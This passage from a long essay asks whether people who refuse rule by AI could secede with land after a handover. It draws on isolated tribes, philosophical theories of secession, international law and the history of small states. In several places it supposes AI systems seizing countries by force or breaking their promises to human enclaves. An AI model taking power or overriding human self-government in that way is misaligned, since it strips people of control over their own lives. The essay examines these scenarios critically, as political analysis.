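Members of these tribes trade with their neighbours, vote in American elections and hire American lawyers. People who wanted nothing to do with an AI civilization would have more in common with isolated peoples, most of them small groups in the Amazon. Many avoid outsiders because earlier encounters brought killings or epidemics. They have signed no treaties, and governments protect them mainly by keeping everyone else away.

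North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands, is the best-known example. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Vidal Portman, carried off an elderly couple and four children. The couple soon died, and he sent the children back with presents. Indian anthropologists began leaving gifts on the beach in 1967 and had a friendly meeting with the islanders in 1991, but the government ended these visits a few years later. It now forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles of the island, under a regulation from 1956.

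Intruders still reach North Sentinel Island. In November 2018 John Allen Chau, an American missionary, paid fishermen to take him there, and the islanders killed him. The police arrested the fishermen and left the islanders alone. A few months earlier the home ministry had dropped the island from a list of places that foreigners needed a special permit to visit, although the older ban still applied. In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed briefly and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. The police arrested him within days.

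Even so, the Sentinelese, unlike the other tribes in this section, have kept their land and complete control over their own lives. It helps that they have arrows, that reefs surround their island, and that it has little anyone else wants. The same 1956 regulation covers the Shompen of Great Nicobar, most of whom also avoid outsiders, but they live near one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. In 2022 the Indian government gave environmental clearance to a container port, an airport, a power plant and a new town on their island, partly on land it had reserved for tribes.

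Brazil used to seek out isolated groups and attract them with gifts. Many of those groups lost half their people or more to disease within a few years of contact, and in 1987 the government's indigenous agency, FUNAI, adopted a policy of making no contact unless a group's survival required it. Its field teams use abandoned camps and gardens to work out roughly where a group lives, and then restrict entry. Many of these restrictions lapse unless officials renew them.

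President Jair Bolsonaro's government showed how much depends on the officials who run FUNAI, Brazil's indigenous affairs agency. In 2019 FUNAI removed Bruno Pereira, an experienced specialist, as head of its work with isolated peoples, and in early 2020 it gave the post to a former evangelical missionary. It also renewed some protection orders for only six months at a time. Pereira went on working with indigenous patrols in the Javari Valley, which has more isolated groups than anywhere else in Brazil. In June 2022, men involved in illegal fishing there murdered him and the British journalist Dom Phillips.

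The Tagaeri and Taromenane live in Ecuador's Yasuní region, above some of the country's largest oil reserves. Ecuador created a zone closed to oil drilling and logging for them in 1999 but did not fix its boundaries until 2007. Members of a neighbouring people, the Waorani, killed groups of them in 2003 and 2013, as loggers, roads and oil operations encroached on the forest. In a judgment published in March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Ecuador had violated the rights of the Tagaeri and Taromenane, including their rights to life and collective property. This was the court's first ruling on peoples in voluntary isolation.

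The Court treated the isolation of the Tagaeri and Taromenane as an exercise of self-determination, and required the government to take precautions even without scientific certainty about how an oil project would affect them. That duty matters because the two groups cannot testify, and probably don't know that anyone has sold the right to drill beneath them. Dissenters who refused all use of AI might understand just as little about what an outside power was doing at their border. A rule that put the burden of proof on the outside power would help them, but only if someone could apply it.

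The judges also told Ecuador to carry out the result of a 2023 referendum, in which about 59 percent of voters chose to leave the oil in one Yasuní block underground. The government had already said it would need until the end of 2029 to close the wells. In October 2025 Survival International, which campaigns for isolated peoples, counted 196 such groups worldwide and warned that half could disappear within ten years. That is an advocate's forecast, but the threats behind it are familiar, mainly loggers, miners and ranchers who want the land.

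### How promised land is lost

The stronger side usually decided what its promise meant. Marshall used the tribes' acceptance of protection as evidence of their dependence, and the justices in 1903 read an emergency exception into a clause that contained none. Hong Kong's charter has a similar weakness, since Beijing can interpret it. Dissenters might draft more carefully than the Sioux commissioners did, but a power far better at argument than the dissenters could probably interpret almost any text as it wanted. Dissenters would do better to bargain over who settles disputes than over the wording.

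Land can also become valuable after the promise. Putting an enclave on poor land only delays the problem, because new technology could give an outside power a use for a desert or a stretch of seabed. Compensation did little to deter the United States from taking the Black Hills, since it paid the land's 1877 value with modest interest a century later. One mine there, the Homestake, produced about 40 million ounces of gold. To deter a taking, a penalty would have to exceed what the outside power stood to gain, and someone would have to be able to collect it.

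When common land is divided into private plots, it can be lost even if no treaty is broken. An enclave could prevent this by holding its land in common and forbidding sales. The American version is trust status, which keeps land in Indian ownership by requiring federal approval to sell it, so owners gain security but lose some autonomy. An enclave that wanted both security and full autonomy would have to hold the title itself and turn down good offers. It would also need a rule about who may sign for everyone, and the outside power would have to respect that rule, whereas US commissioners ignored the Sioux's even though it was a good one.

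Finally, protection has depended on whoever held office. Jackson would not enforce *Worcester*, and Grant withdrew the Army from the Black Hills without telling the public. An AI system that never retired or lost an election might be steadier, but the tribes' recoveries also depended on changes of office. A later Congress let the Sioux take their claim to court, later judges revived *Worcester*, and later presidents stopped trying to end the tribes' recognition. If an outside power with fixed views misread its promise to an enclave, the dissenters could not wait for a successor to correct the mistake.

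## Do dissenters have a right to secede with land and resources?

Most people who refused an AI handover would have no claim like that of the Cherokee and the Sioux, who governed their land before the United States existed. They would be citizens of ordinary countries, living among neighbours who had accepted the handover, and their enclave would have to come out of territory that a state already governs. Removing that territory from the state's control would be secession, and philosophers disagree about who may secede.

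Secession differs from emigration because emigrants leave the land behind. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, a review of a 1991 book by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, explains how it also differs from revolution: revolutionaries deny that the government should rule anyone, while secessionists deny only that it should rule them and the territory they occupy.

A right to secede can also be a mere permission or a stronger claim-right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, a group with a permission does nothing wrong by trying to leave, but others are still allowed to stop it. A group with a claim-right can demand that nobody interfere. Dissenters would need a claim-right, because the outside power could easily stop them. A serious enough danger, such as a regional war, can defeat even a claim-right.

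### Injustice, consent and nationhood

Buchanan thinks a group may secede without the state's agreement only as a last resort against serious injustice. He counts three such injustices: genocide or other large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and the state's persistent violation of an agreement that gave the group self-government within the state. More recently he has considered adding the state's refusal to negotiate such an agreement. Seymour (2007), in *Secession as a Remedial Right*, would add the denial of such self-government.

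Under Buchanan's theory, dissenters' right to secede depends largely on how the handover happened. If AI systems seized a country, its people could claim it back, as the Baltic republics did when they left the Soviet Union in 1991. If a legitimate government instead handed over control after a fair vote, and the AI systems then respected everyone's basic rights, dissenters would have suffered none of the three injustices. They could ask for self-government within the new order but not for a state. They would gain a right to secede if the AI systems agreed to self-government and then kept violating the agreement, but AI systems that did this would probably ignore that right too.

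According to Webb's *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?* (2006), the political theorist Harry Beran thinks a state has no enforceable moral claim on people who have not freely agreed to it. If most members of a group want to leave, he thinks the state should normally let them, even if it has treated them well. This view suits dissenters much better than one that would require them to show that the AI government had harmed them.

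Beran lists six exceptions, though, and two of them could exclude most enclaves. He would let a state refuse if the seceding area lies entirely inside its borders, or if the area is culturally, economically or militarily essential to it. In *La secesión reconsiderada*, McGee (2000) rejects all six. He points out that the Vatican lies entirely inside Rome and that an island nation is also surrounded, and he argues that being surrounded shouldn't matter as long as people and goods can move freely. He notes that the military exception could have justified German or Soviet control of Poland as a buffer zone. An outside power with large plans for energy or defence could call almost any land essential.

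Christopher Wellman, another philosopher, thinks the argument from consent would justify too much secession. If anyone could withdraw from the state at will, as people can leave a marriage or a church, its territory would be full of gaps and it could no longer keep the peace. In *A Theory of Secession*, he argues that a group may secede if a majority in the territory votes for it and both the new state and the one it leaves behind could perform the necessary functions of a state. The group need not share a culture or have suffered any injustice. Wellman is not enthusiastic about secession itself. He compares the right to secede to the right to no-fault divorce, which a person can defend while thinking that too many couples separate.

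Others reserve the strongest claims for nations or peoples. The political theorist David Miller argues that nations have a "strong claim" to a state of their own because they may need one to protect their distinctive character and to carry out their members' obligations to one another. He does not call this claim a right. Margaret Moore, also a political theorist, replaces the nation with a political people, a group that shares a political identity, has a history of cooperation, is willing and able to govern a territory, and occupies it justly.

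The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz defend a right that belongs to what they call encompassing groups. As Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, explain, such a group has a culture that shapes most of its members' lives, and people usually belong to it by growing up in it. If it forms a substantial majority in a territory, it may decide whether that territory should become a state. Margalit and Raz attach further conditions:

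- An overwhelming majority must want independence, and the wish must be an enduring one.
- The group must be seeking to protect its prosperity and self-respect. Katanga, a mineral-rich province of the Congo, could not secede just to keep its uranium mines to itself.
- The new state must be likely to respect the basic rights of everyone living there.
- Measures such as free trade or demilitarized zones must prevent grave damage to the legitimate interests of other countries.

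### Who would be leaving whom?

All of these theories assume that a group leaves a state that stays in place, but a handover makes that assumption doubtful. If a country's parliament gives its powers to an AI system, the people who refuse may reasonably argue that they have not left, since they still accept the constitution they have always lived under.

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) offers dissenters some support. Locke argued that a legislature cannot transfer the power the people delegated to it, and that delivering a people into subjection to a foreign power dissolves the government, leaving them free to set up a new one. His reasoning seems to apply to any ruler the people did not authorize, though an AI government might not count as foreign.

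Locke's argument is much weaker if the people themselves vote for the handover, because he also believed that anyone who joins a political community agrees to be bound by its majority. Dissenters would then need to argue that a majority may choose who governs but may not permanently give up that choice. This limit is plausible because later majorities could not reverse the decision, but many constitutions already contain commitments that are very hard to undo.

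If, as the dissenters claim, the majority is the group that is leaving, the handover resembles what philosophers call irredentist secession, in which part of a state breaks away to join another power. Wellman's rule requires a departing group to leave the remaining state able to function, so the majority would owe the dissenters enough land, energy and infrastructure to run a workable country. If the dissenters are instead the ones seceding, they have to show that they can manage alone.

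One precedent is Singapore, which became independent in 1965 because Malaysia expelled it. Nobody thinks Singapore had to prove an injustice before it could govern itself. But Singapore already had a territory and a government. The argument that dissenters are only keeping the existing constitution works best for a whole country, or a province with its own institutions, where most people refuse the handover. A dissenter in a city where nine-tenths of the residents voted for the handover could stay loyal to the old constitution but could hardly claim the city.

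If AI systems took over by force, dissenters could also use the distinction Margalit and Raz draw between a right to self-determination and a right to recover land after an invasion. Under the second right, people who have just lost their land by force are entitled to have it back before anyone examines who had the better claim to it. This right holds only against a recent occupier, so dissenters who spent decades under an AI government before anyone heard their case would have to rely on self-determination instead.

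### Could an enclave perform a state's functions?

No enclave could defend itself against a superintelligence. If the functions of a state included defence against any attacker, Wellman's condition would rule out every enclave and most existing countries. Angell and Huseby (2023) argue in *Secession and Political Capacity* that the functions of a state can't include this. Wellman and Andrew Altman accept that a colony keeps its right to independence even when the colonizer has made independence impossible. If unjust threats could cancel the right, a stronger power could defeat any claim by threatening the claimant.

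The enclave's weakness would therefore not count against its right, though having the right would not make it any stronger. The enclave must still protect the human rights of its own residents. Angell and Huseby think that health care and education would be the hardest services for a small state to provide, but they argue that even tiny states could manage. Monaco provides both, and it covers about two square kilometres. They also imagine Jeff Bezos turning an Amazon warehouse into a state of a hundred citizens called Amazonia, which could fly in its doctors and tutors. Poorer communities could pool their services or send people to hospitals in a willing neighbouring state.

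Angell and Huseby extend the argument to a single person. A hermit who has already been to school, and who refuses medical treatment as any competent adult may, needs only food, water and shelter. If she can provide those for herself, her one-person state meets Wellman's condition. They find this result attractive because it respects people who want to organize their lives in unusual ways. A critic could treat it as a reason to doubt the theory, since Wellman introduced his condition to prevent territory from breaking up like this.

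An enclave of families faces more demanding tests than a hermit does, because children cannot waive schooling or medicine. Altman and Wellman ask only for adequate protection, enough to give people sufficient prospects for a decent life. An enclave of several million people could probably meet a standard of medical care fixed at the level of a good hospital today. But if the standard rose with what the outside power could do, the enclave would eventually fail to meet it, and the outside power could cite that failure as a reason to take over. Dissenters would therefore have a strong interest in fixing the standard in advance.

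An enclave's right to secede would also depend heavily on trade. Angell and Huseby note that hardly any country makes all its own medicines, so an enclave that imports them should not lose its right for that reason. They argue that if the United States stopped willing countries from selling to Amazonia, it would be interfering, not merely declining to help. This argument would protect an enclave that several AI civilizations were willing to supply. But if a single outside power controlled every source of medicine, it could decline to sell, and that would be harder to call interference.

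The encyclopedia's entry objects to Wellman on different grounds, the risk of violence. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, and it would have been unreasonable to ask the Norwegians to prove an injustice. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia helped set off a war. The entry therefore prefers Wellman's rule where the risk of violence is low and Buchanan's where it is high. In a handover, dissenters would then have the best claim to an independent state when the outside power is least likely to object. If it seemed ready to use force, they might be entitled only to self-government within its order, unless they faced grave injustice. This is a reasonable way to avoid wars between humans, but a power that wanted to keep everyone could exploit it by threatening force.

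Wellman also denies the right to secede to groups that would create a less just or less democratic state. An enclave like the strictest Amish communities might fail that test because it would offer little schooling and put strong pressure on anyone who leaves, though such communities have the best prospects of lasting for generations. Webb points out that many real secessionist movements are traditional and would reject liberal conditions, so liberal theorists must either exclude most of them or accept that some new states will give their citizens fewer rights.

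### People who share only a refusal

Ten million dissenters spread evenly through the world would be one person in 830. They would not be a majority in any town, so they could not win a vote under Wellman's rule, and they would not meet Beran's requirement that the group live together.

The national theories suit dissenters even less. Margalit and Raz contrast groups that have a right to self-determination with the fiction-reading public, which has no right to a state because its members share only one activity. Refusing AI rule is a more serious commitment than reading fiction, but it doesn't give people a common language, customs or upbringing. A secular engineer in Seoul and an evangelical farmer in Brazil might both reject AI rule and agree on little else. Margalit and Raz also say that a group that isn't a majority anywhere has no right to self-determination, and that its members may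 at most have a right to immigrate as individuals.

Dissenters might become a people later. Moore's conditions include a history of cooperation, which the residents of an enclave would build over a generation or two of governing themselves. Under her theory, their claim to the territory would therefore be stronger once they already held it. The Amish and the tribal nations already meet most of her conditions, so existing communities like these that refuse AI would have a much better claim than a new movement.

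The idea of a permanent minority may fit dissenters better than any of the main theories. The encyclopedia defines this as a group that disagrees with the state's most basic purposes and can never expect to win the argument by voting. People who think humans must govern themselves would be in that position under an AI government. But no philosopher has worked out a full theory of such a group's rights, and disagreement alone would not show which land the group should have. The political theorist Anna Stilz thinks a persistently alienated minority deserves some institutional response, usually self-government within the state.

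Scattered dissenters would have to gather somewhere, and the people already living there would bear some of the burden. Lister argues that the leading theories of secession would make population transfers almost inevitable in practice, though no major theorist supports forced ones. If the dissenters' equal share of land had the world's average population density, about ten million people would already live there. Choosing emptier land would displace fewer people, but land is usually empty because it is dry, cold or remote. The organizers could instead pay people to move, let those who stayed keep their old citizenship, and open the enclave years before the handover so that nobody had to leave in a hurry.

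| Theory | Dissenters who live together, after a fair vote | Scattered dissenters, after a fair vote | After AI systems seize control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | Self-government within the new order | The same, if they gather | A right to reclaim the territory |
| Beran | A right to secede, unless an exception applies | No territory to claim | A strong claim, since nobody consented |
| Wellman | A right to secede if the enclave can function | No majority anywhere | A right to self-government |
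| Miller | A strong claim if they are a nation | None as dissenters | A strong claim for nations |
| Moore | A claim if they are a political people | None until they gather and cooperate | A claim for existing peoples |
| Margalit and Raz | A right if they share an encompassing culture | None | A right to recover land recently lost |

Margalit and Raz would have preferred an impartial tribunal to decide whether a group may secede, but they leave the decision to the group because no tribunal has reliable power to enforce its rulings. An AI government might be able to create such a tribunal, which would weaken their main reason for leaving the decision to the dissenters. But an AI would then be judging whether people could escape AI judgment, and the dissenters could fairly object that a tribunal set up by the AI government would not be impartial.

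### How much could they take?

The simplest rule is that everyone keeps what they already own. McGee defends a version of it, arguing that assets belong to individuals, not governments, so only the owners should choose which country their assets are in. Dissenters who own farms would bring them, while those who rent would bring no land. The resulting territory would be thousands of separate plots, mostly owned by a few wealthy dissenters. Owning land also doesn't make someone sovereign over it, because landowners everywhere hold their titles under a state's laws. And present holdings reflect a good deal of conquest, including the loss of tribal land through allotment.

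Giving each person an equal share avoids these problems. *Secession as a Human Right* (2004) bases a right to secede on the idea that territory and the other gifts of nature belong equally to everyone. Angell and Huseby reach a similar rule for a different reason. They worry that people would secede to take more than their share, so they require secessionists to leave everyone else with at least as many resources per person as the secessionists will have.

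Ten million people are about 0.12 percent of a world population of 8.3 billion. The same share of the Earth's land is about 180,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Cambodia, or 1.8 hectares per person, though these figures depend on what counts as land.

| What people divide | World total | Share of 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| All land | 149 million km² | About 180,000 km² |
| All land except Antarctica | About 135 million km² | About 163,000 km² |
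| Cropland | About 16 million km² | About 19,000 km² |

Nineteen thousand square kilometres of cropland, a little less than the area of Slovenia, would give each person about a fifth of a hectare, which could feed them if yields stayed high. A fair division would probably go by value, since a hectare of Iowa is worth far more to a farmer than a hectare of the Sahara. But an outside power might value the Sahara more for its sunlight, which could make a bargain easier because each side could give up the land it wanted less.

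The size of an equal share also depends on who counts as a claimant. If the outside power contained a trillion digital minds and each had a claim equal to a human's, the dissenters' share of the Earth's land would fall from 180,000 square kilometres to about 1,500, slightly less than Greater London. People who believe that AIs can have moral standing, as many successionists do, would have some reason to divide the land this way. Dissenters could answer that the makers of these minds chose how many to create, and that nobody should be able to shrink another person's share by copying themselves. They would also want to settle their share before the copying began.

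Locke's own rule for taking things from nature is less strict than equal division. In the *Second Treatise*, a person may make land their own by working it, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Dissenters could easily meet this condition, since they would leave more than 99.8 percent of the land. It is harder to say what the condition would require of the outside power when it took the rest.

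In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick read Locke's condition on claiming unowned things as a ban on making others worse off than if the things had stayed unowned. An outside power could take nearly everything, leave the dissenters without land, and still meet this condition by supplying them with food, medicine and comfortable houses. But Nozick also held that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, and that an owner may not do so if every other water hole dries up. An outside power that collected most of the Sun's light would be in much the same position as that owner.

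An equal share seems the best of the three rules for dissenters to argue for. It doesn't depend on what anyone's ancestors owned, it limits greed on both sides, and the share for ten million people would be small. Its weakness is that powerful people would have to agree to it. Wellman compares secession to a divorce in which the richer spouse owes continuing support, but according to the encyclopedia's entry, a court can enforce a divorce settlement and nobody can enforce a secession settlement.

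If the gifts of nature belong equally to everyone, it is hard to see why dissenters' equal share should include only resources on Earth. Dividing a hundred billion galaxies among 8.3 billion people would give each person about 12, so ten million dissenters would have about 120 million. By comparison, Nick Bostrom's preserve would leave one galaxy for all of humanity.

A theory based on a group's attachment to a place would give dissenters no claim to other galaxies, because nobody has lived there and most of them would want to stay on Earth. Locke's rule would also give them little, since they would be no worse off if others took distant stars. A claim to space may be most useful to dissenters as something to trade. They could give up galaxies they would never visit in return for better land or a guarantee that sunlight would keep reaching the Earth.

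### Many communities and one peacekeeper

Some philosophers would avoid fights over secession by building a world in which people can always choose their community. Nozick called his version a framework for utopia. People could form any community they liked, including strict or communist ones, but could not force others to join. A minimal state would stop communities from attacking each other and protect each person's right to leave. Nozick saw that children raised in a closed community would need to learn about the alternatives, which would be difficult for the minimal state to ensure.

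In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas imagined society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. He gave the state an even smaller role than Nozick did, that of keeping the peace between associations without trying to make each of them just. A community that treated its members harshly would therefore face less interference than in Nozick's framework, and members who were too poor or frightened to leave would be in more danger.

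The blogger Scott Alexander described a playful version of secession in a 2014 essay, *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*. A wizard reveals an undiscovered group of islands and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people who want to found a colony. A central government prevents wars, handles harms that spread between islands, such as pollution, and makes sure that children learn about the other islands and can move to them. Because the islands are empty, the story avoids the hardest problem real dissenters would face, which is that someone else would have to give up land.

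All three models need a peacekeeper. In Nozick's framework and Kukathas's archipelago it is a state run by humans, and in Alexander's model it is at first a wizard with great power and no wish to rule. After a handover the peacekeeper would be an AI, like the nightwatchman in *AI 2040*, so people who objected to being governed by AI would still be governed by one. The AI would also be a party to the most important disputes it judged, because it would be the enclave's largest neighbour.

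### What international law grants

International law gives dissenters much less than most philosophers would. In 1970, UN Secretary-General U Thant said the UN did not accept the secession of part of a member state (Day, *The Remedial Right of Secession in International Law*, 2012). According to the encyclopedia, the law recognizes a right to secede unilaterally only for people under colonial domination, unlawful foreign occupation or a regime like apartheid. Treaties also refer to a right of all "peoples" to self-determination, but governments long read this as little more than freedom from European colonialism (Freeman, *The right to self-determination in international politics*).

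In 1998, three years after Quebec narrowly voted against independence, the Supreme Court of Canada advised that the province could not secede unilaterally under Canadian or international law. The court accepted that colonized and subjugated peoples have a right to independence, and left open whether a people denied any meaningful self-government by its state might have one too. Quebecers were in none of these situations. But the court also said that if a clear majority voted to leave on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have to negotiate.

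Dissenters in a democratic country could follow the Canadian approach, under which winning a vote to secede creates a duty to negotiate. This wouldn't help dissenters who are too scattered to win such a vote. If AI systems imposed their rule, dissenters could argue that they were a subjugated people, though lawyers wrote that legal category with human conquerors in mind and no court has applied it to an AI.

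The other main authority is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in February 2008. In July 2010 the court advised, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law, because international law contains no general ban on declaring independence. The court did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to separate, or whether injustice can create one, though supporters of secession sometimes cite the opinion as a right to leave. Dissenters could therefore lawfully declare independence, but other states would not have to accept the declaration.

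The legal basis for a claim to resources is clearer. Article 1 of both main human rights covenants of 1966 gives peoples a right to control their natural wealth, as *Natural Resources, Collective Self-Determination, and Secession* (2018) discusses, and prohibits depriving a people of its means of subsistence. An enclave could rely on this article if its residents counted as a people, but a movement of individuals who shared a political conviction probably could not.

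Dissenters would do better to get their right written into the handover agreement. Ethiopia's constitution contains a right to secede, with a super-majority requirement and a waiting period. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such clauses tempt minorities to threaten to leave whenever they lose a vote. Buchanan answers that hurdles like Ethiopia's can control this temptation, and that an exit clause may persuade hesitant partners to join a union whose workings nobody can predict. His second point applies strongly to a union with a superintelligence, which would be among the hardest to predict.

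The timing would matter as much as the wording. According to *State Practice and International Law*, a declaration of independence does not make a state by itself. The new government needs effective control of its territory and recognition by other states, above all by the one losing the land. After a handover, an AI would govern that state. An enclave that obtained its borders and recognition from human governments beforehand would at least begin as a state, without needing an AI's permission.

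## How have small states survived beside great powers?

An enclave that obtained recognized borders before a handover would still be a small country beside a far stronger neighbour. Monaco, Andorra and San Marino have been in that position since the Middle Ages, though their neighbours could have occupied them in a day. These examples make survival look more likely than it was, because they leave out the small states that failed. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of what is now Germany, had about 300 more or less self-governing territories in 1789. By 1815 about 40 German states were left, and of the small ones only Liechtenstein and Luxembourg are independent today.

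### How often states die

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) was the first systematic study of why states disappear. It used event history analysis, which follows each state over time and estimates what raises or lowers its risk of dying. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, even after Fazal adjusted for power and alliances. A state's own power was only weakly related to its survival.

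Buffer states are vulnerable because each rival fears the other will seize the land between them, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to seize it first. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and it disappeared as an independent state for more than a century.

*The Return of Conquest* (Fazal, 2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. One state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point. By this definition, an enclave that signed over its foreign policy in return for protection would count as dead from the start, even if it ran its own schools and courts.

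Formal diplomatic recognition seems to have helped small states survive. African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with Britain or France were more likely to lose their independence than states in Latin America and the Middle East, where the same powers kept consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Nagpur but never opened diplomatic missions there, and invasion often followed. But Britain may have withheld missions from states it already hoped to absorb, in which case an embassy was more a sign of safety than a cause of it.

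*Political Geography and the Survival of States*, a 2025 book chapter, considers another explanation for the result on buffer states: territorial disputes may both make states buffers and lead to their destruction. If so, dissenters should worry less about living between two AI civilizations than about settling on land that one of them already claims.

### Does the norm against conquest still hold?

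Conquest and occupation rarely eliminated states after 1945. The exceptions include North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990, which an American-led coalition reversed. Powerful states still interfered with weak ones, usually by replacing the government and leaving the border unchanged, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. An enclave would gain little from that restraint, because its borders would remain while administrators loyal to the outside power ran it.

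Fazal, in *State Death*, attributes much of small states' survival to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced. She also thinks nuclear weapons made great powers more cautious, and that trade let countries get one another's resources without war. The norm might still protect an enclave in a world of AI civilizations if they had reasons to keep it, but a superintelligence that could take land with almost no effort would have little need to trade for it.

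The norm against conquest has weakened recently. In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), Fazal calls it a crumbling pillar of the international order. She fears small seizures more than large ones because they provoke weaker responses. Other countries did little beyond imposing sanctions when Russia took Crimea in 2014, and they hardly responded when Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023. In *The Prohibition of Annexations and The Foundations of Modern International Law*, the law professors Brunk and Hakimi also consider the ban on annexation at risk. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* attributes the ban's survival to American security commitments, which are now in doubt.

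In November 2026, Ukraine rejected an American proposal to redraw the borders of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions so that Russia could claim to have captured both, according to Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026). The White House still wanted a peace deal by early January. Some writers would accept a change of border, and *The Price of Peace in Ukraine*, an essay on the University of Maryland's site, argues that one could end the war. If Russia keeps land that other governments then recognize as Russian, the norm against conquest will have failed its most important test since 1945, though the norm may still have helped Ukraine get enough aid to survive as a state.

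Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory, fared better. President Donald Trump repeatedly threatened to annex it, and threatened European allies with tariffs that would last until the United States controlled it. On 22 September 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a security agreement that stops short of a takeover (Sutherland, *Trump's Deal With Denmark*, 2026). Trump said it gave Washington "permanent control over security", while Denmark and Greenland insisted that they had not compromised Greenland's sovereignty (Reuters, *Greenland, Denmark say Trump deal won't compromise sovereignty*, 2026).

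A general return to conquest still looks unlikely, since most borders have gone undisputed for decades and settled borders rarely become disputed. But the norm against conquest depends heavily on one country and can weaken within a single presidency, so it would be risky to design an enclave with no other protection.

### Having little worth taking

San Marino covers 61 square kilometres around a mountain in central Italy. In 1797 it declined an offer of more territory from Napoleon's envoy. That was shrewd, because extra land would have given some later neighbour a grievance. The Kingdom of Italy, founded in 1861, signed a treaty of friendship with San Marino the next year. Annexing it would have gained Italy only a few thousand people and a small area of land.

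The people of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, had little that outsiders wanted, but in 1946 the United States Navy moved all 167 of them to another atoll so that it could test nuclear weapons on Bikini. It chose Bikini partly because it was remote and had few inhabitants. The next year the United States took on a United Nations trusteeship that obliged it to protect the islanders against the loss of their land, but it kept testing in the Marshall Islands until 1958. Some Bikinians returned in the 1970s but had to leave again in 1978 because of the radiation.

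Dissenters who chose an empty place for safety would face the same risk if the outside power needed a site for things it did not want near its own cities. An enclave's survival would therefore depend more on how little the outside power lost by sparing it than on the land being worthless.

### A guarantor with its own reasons

The Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia became independent in 1986, and Palau in 1994, all in free association with the United States. Each country governs itself and conducts its own diplomacy, while the United States is responsible for its defence. The United States can keep other countries' armed forces out of the islands and their waters. In return, it provides aid, which Congress renewed in 2024 at $7.1 billion over twenty years, and lets the islanders live and work in America without a visa.

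Palau has about 18,000 people and could not stop a warship. It is fairly safe because, together with the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia, it stretches across an area of ocean about as wide as the continental United States, and American planners don't want a rival's navy there. The Marshall Islands also hosts an important American missile range. The country still sued the United States in 2014 for failing to pursue nuclear disarmament. American judges dismissed the case, and American aid continued.

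Ukraine received a much weaker promise. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders, and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine, and Russia later invaded. Outside help has since varied with politics in Washington. Meduza's *European official fears Ukraine may have to make major concessions* (2026) reports that American negotiators told both sides the current talks might be the last real chance for a deal before Democrats took control of Congress and pressed for more aid.

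After a handover, an enclave's guarantor would have to be another AI civilization or an advanced AI that humans still controlled, and it would need a lasting reason to protect the enclave. The case of the Pacific states suggests that rivalry could provide one. If two AI civilizations each wanted to keep the other out of a region, either might find it easier to protect an enclave there than to occupy the region. But the enclave could easily lose its protection if the guarantor lost interest, and a guarantor that stayed interested would expect a say in what the enclave did.

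### Rivals on either side: Bhutan and Sikkim

In 1947 Bhutan and Sikkim were neighbouring Buddhist monarchies in the Himalayas, between India and Tibet. Both had been under British influence, and both made treaties with newly independent India. After Chinese troops entered Tibet in 1950, they lay between two rivals, India and China. Today Bhutan is a member of the United Nations and Sikkim is an Indian state.

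India's treaties with Bhutan and Sikkim differed from the start. Bhutan agreed in 1949 to be guided by India's advice on external relations, and India promised not to interfere in its internal administration. Sikkim became a protectorate in 1950, with India taking over its defence and foreign relations and gaining the right to station troops there. By Fazal's definition, Sikkim stopped being a state then, 25 years before India annexed it.

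Bhutan used its greater freedom to gain international recognition, and it joined the United Nations in 1971 with India's support. Sikkim's ruler, Palden Thondup Namgyal, also wanted a looser treaty but had less freedom to negotiate one, and his position at home was weak. Most of his subjects were of Nepali descent, but the electoral system reserved half the elected seats for the Bhutia and Lepcha minority. Protests against his rule broke out in 1973, and India took over the administration. A party friendly to India won 31 of the 32 seats in the next election.

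In April 1975 Indian troops disarmed the palace guard in Sikkim. A few days later India held a referendum in which, by the official count, 59,637 people voted to abolish the monarchy and join India and 1,496 voted against. Many people in Sikkim had real reasons to want the king gone, but they voted with a foreign army in the capital, and the ballot combined the monarchy and independence in a single question. China objected but took no further action.

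The cases of Sikkim and Bhutan suggest that lying between rivals protects a state only if one of them would act on its behalf. China's hostility gave India a reason to hold Sikkim more tightly, as Fazal's theory predicts. Bhutan faced the same danger and survived, which suggests it was helped by its better treaty, its seat at the United Nations and its lack of a large opposition that India could support. Two cases aren't enough to separate these causes, and India may have found Bhutan's cooperation sufficient.

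Bhutan's rulers feared that their Nepali-speaking minority would lead to the loss of the country's independence, as in Sikkim. Around 1990 they stripped many of the minority's members of citizenship and drove about 100,000 people out of the country. An enclave that feared infiltration by an outside power could treat its own doubters the same way. Bhutan is still not secure. China has built villages on land that Bhutan claims, and Fazal lists Bhutan among the buffer states at risk if the norm against conquest keeps eroding.

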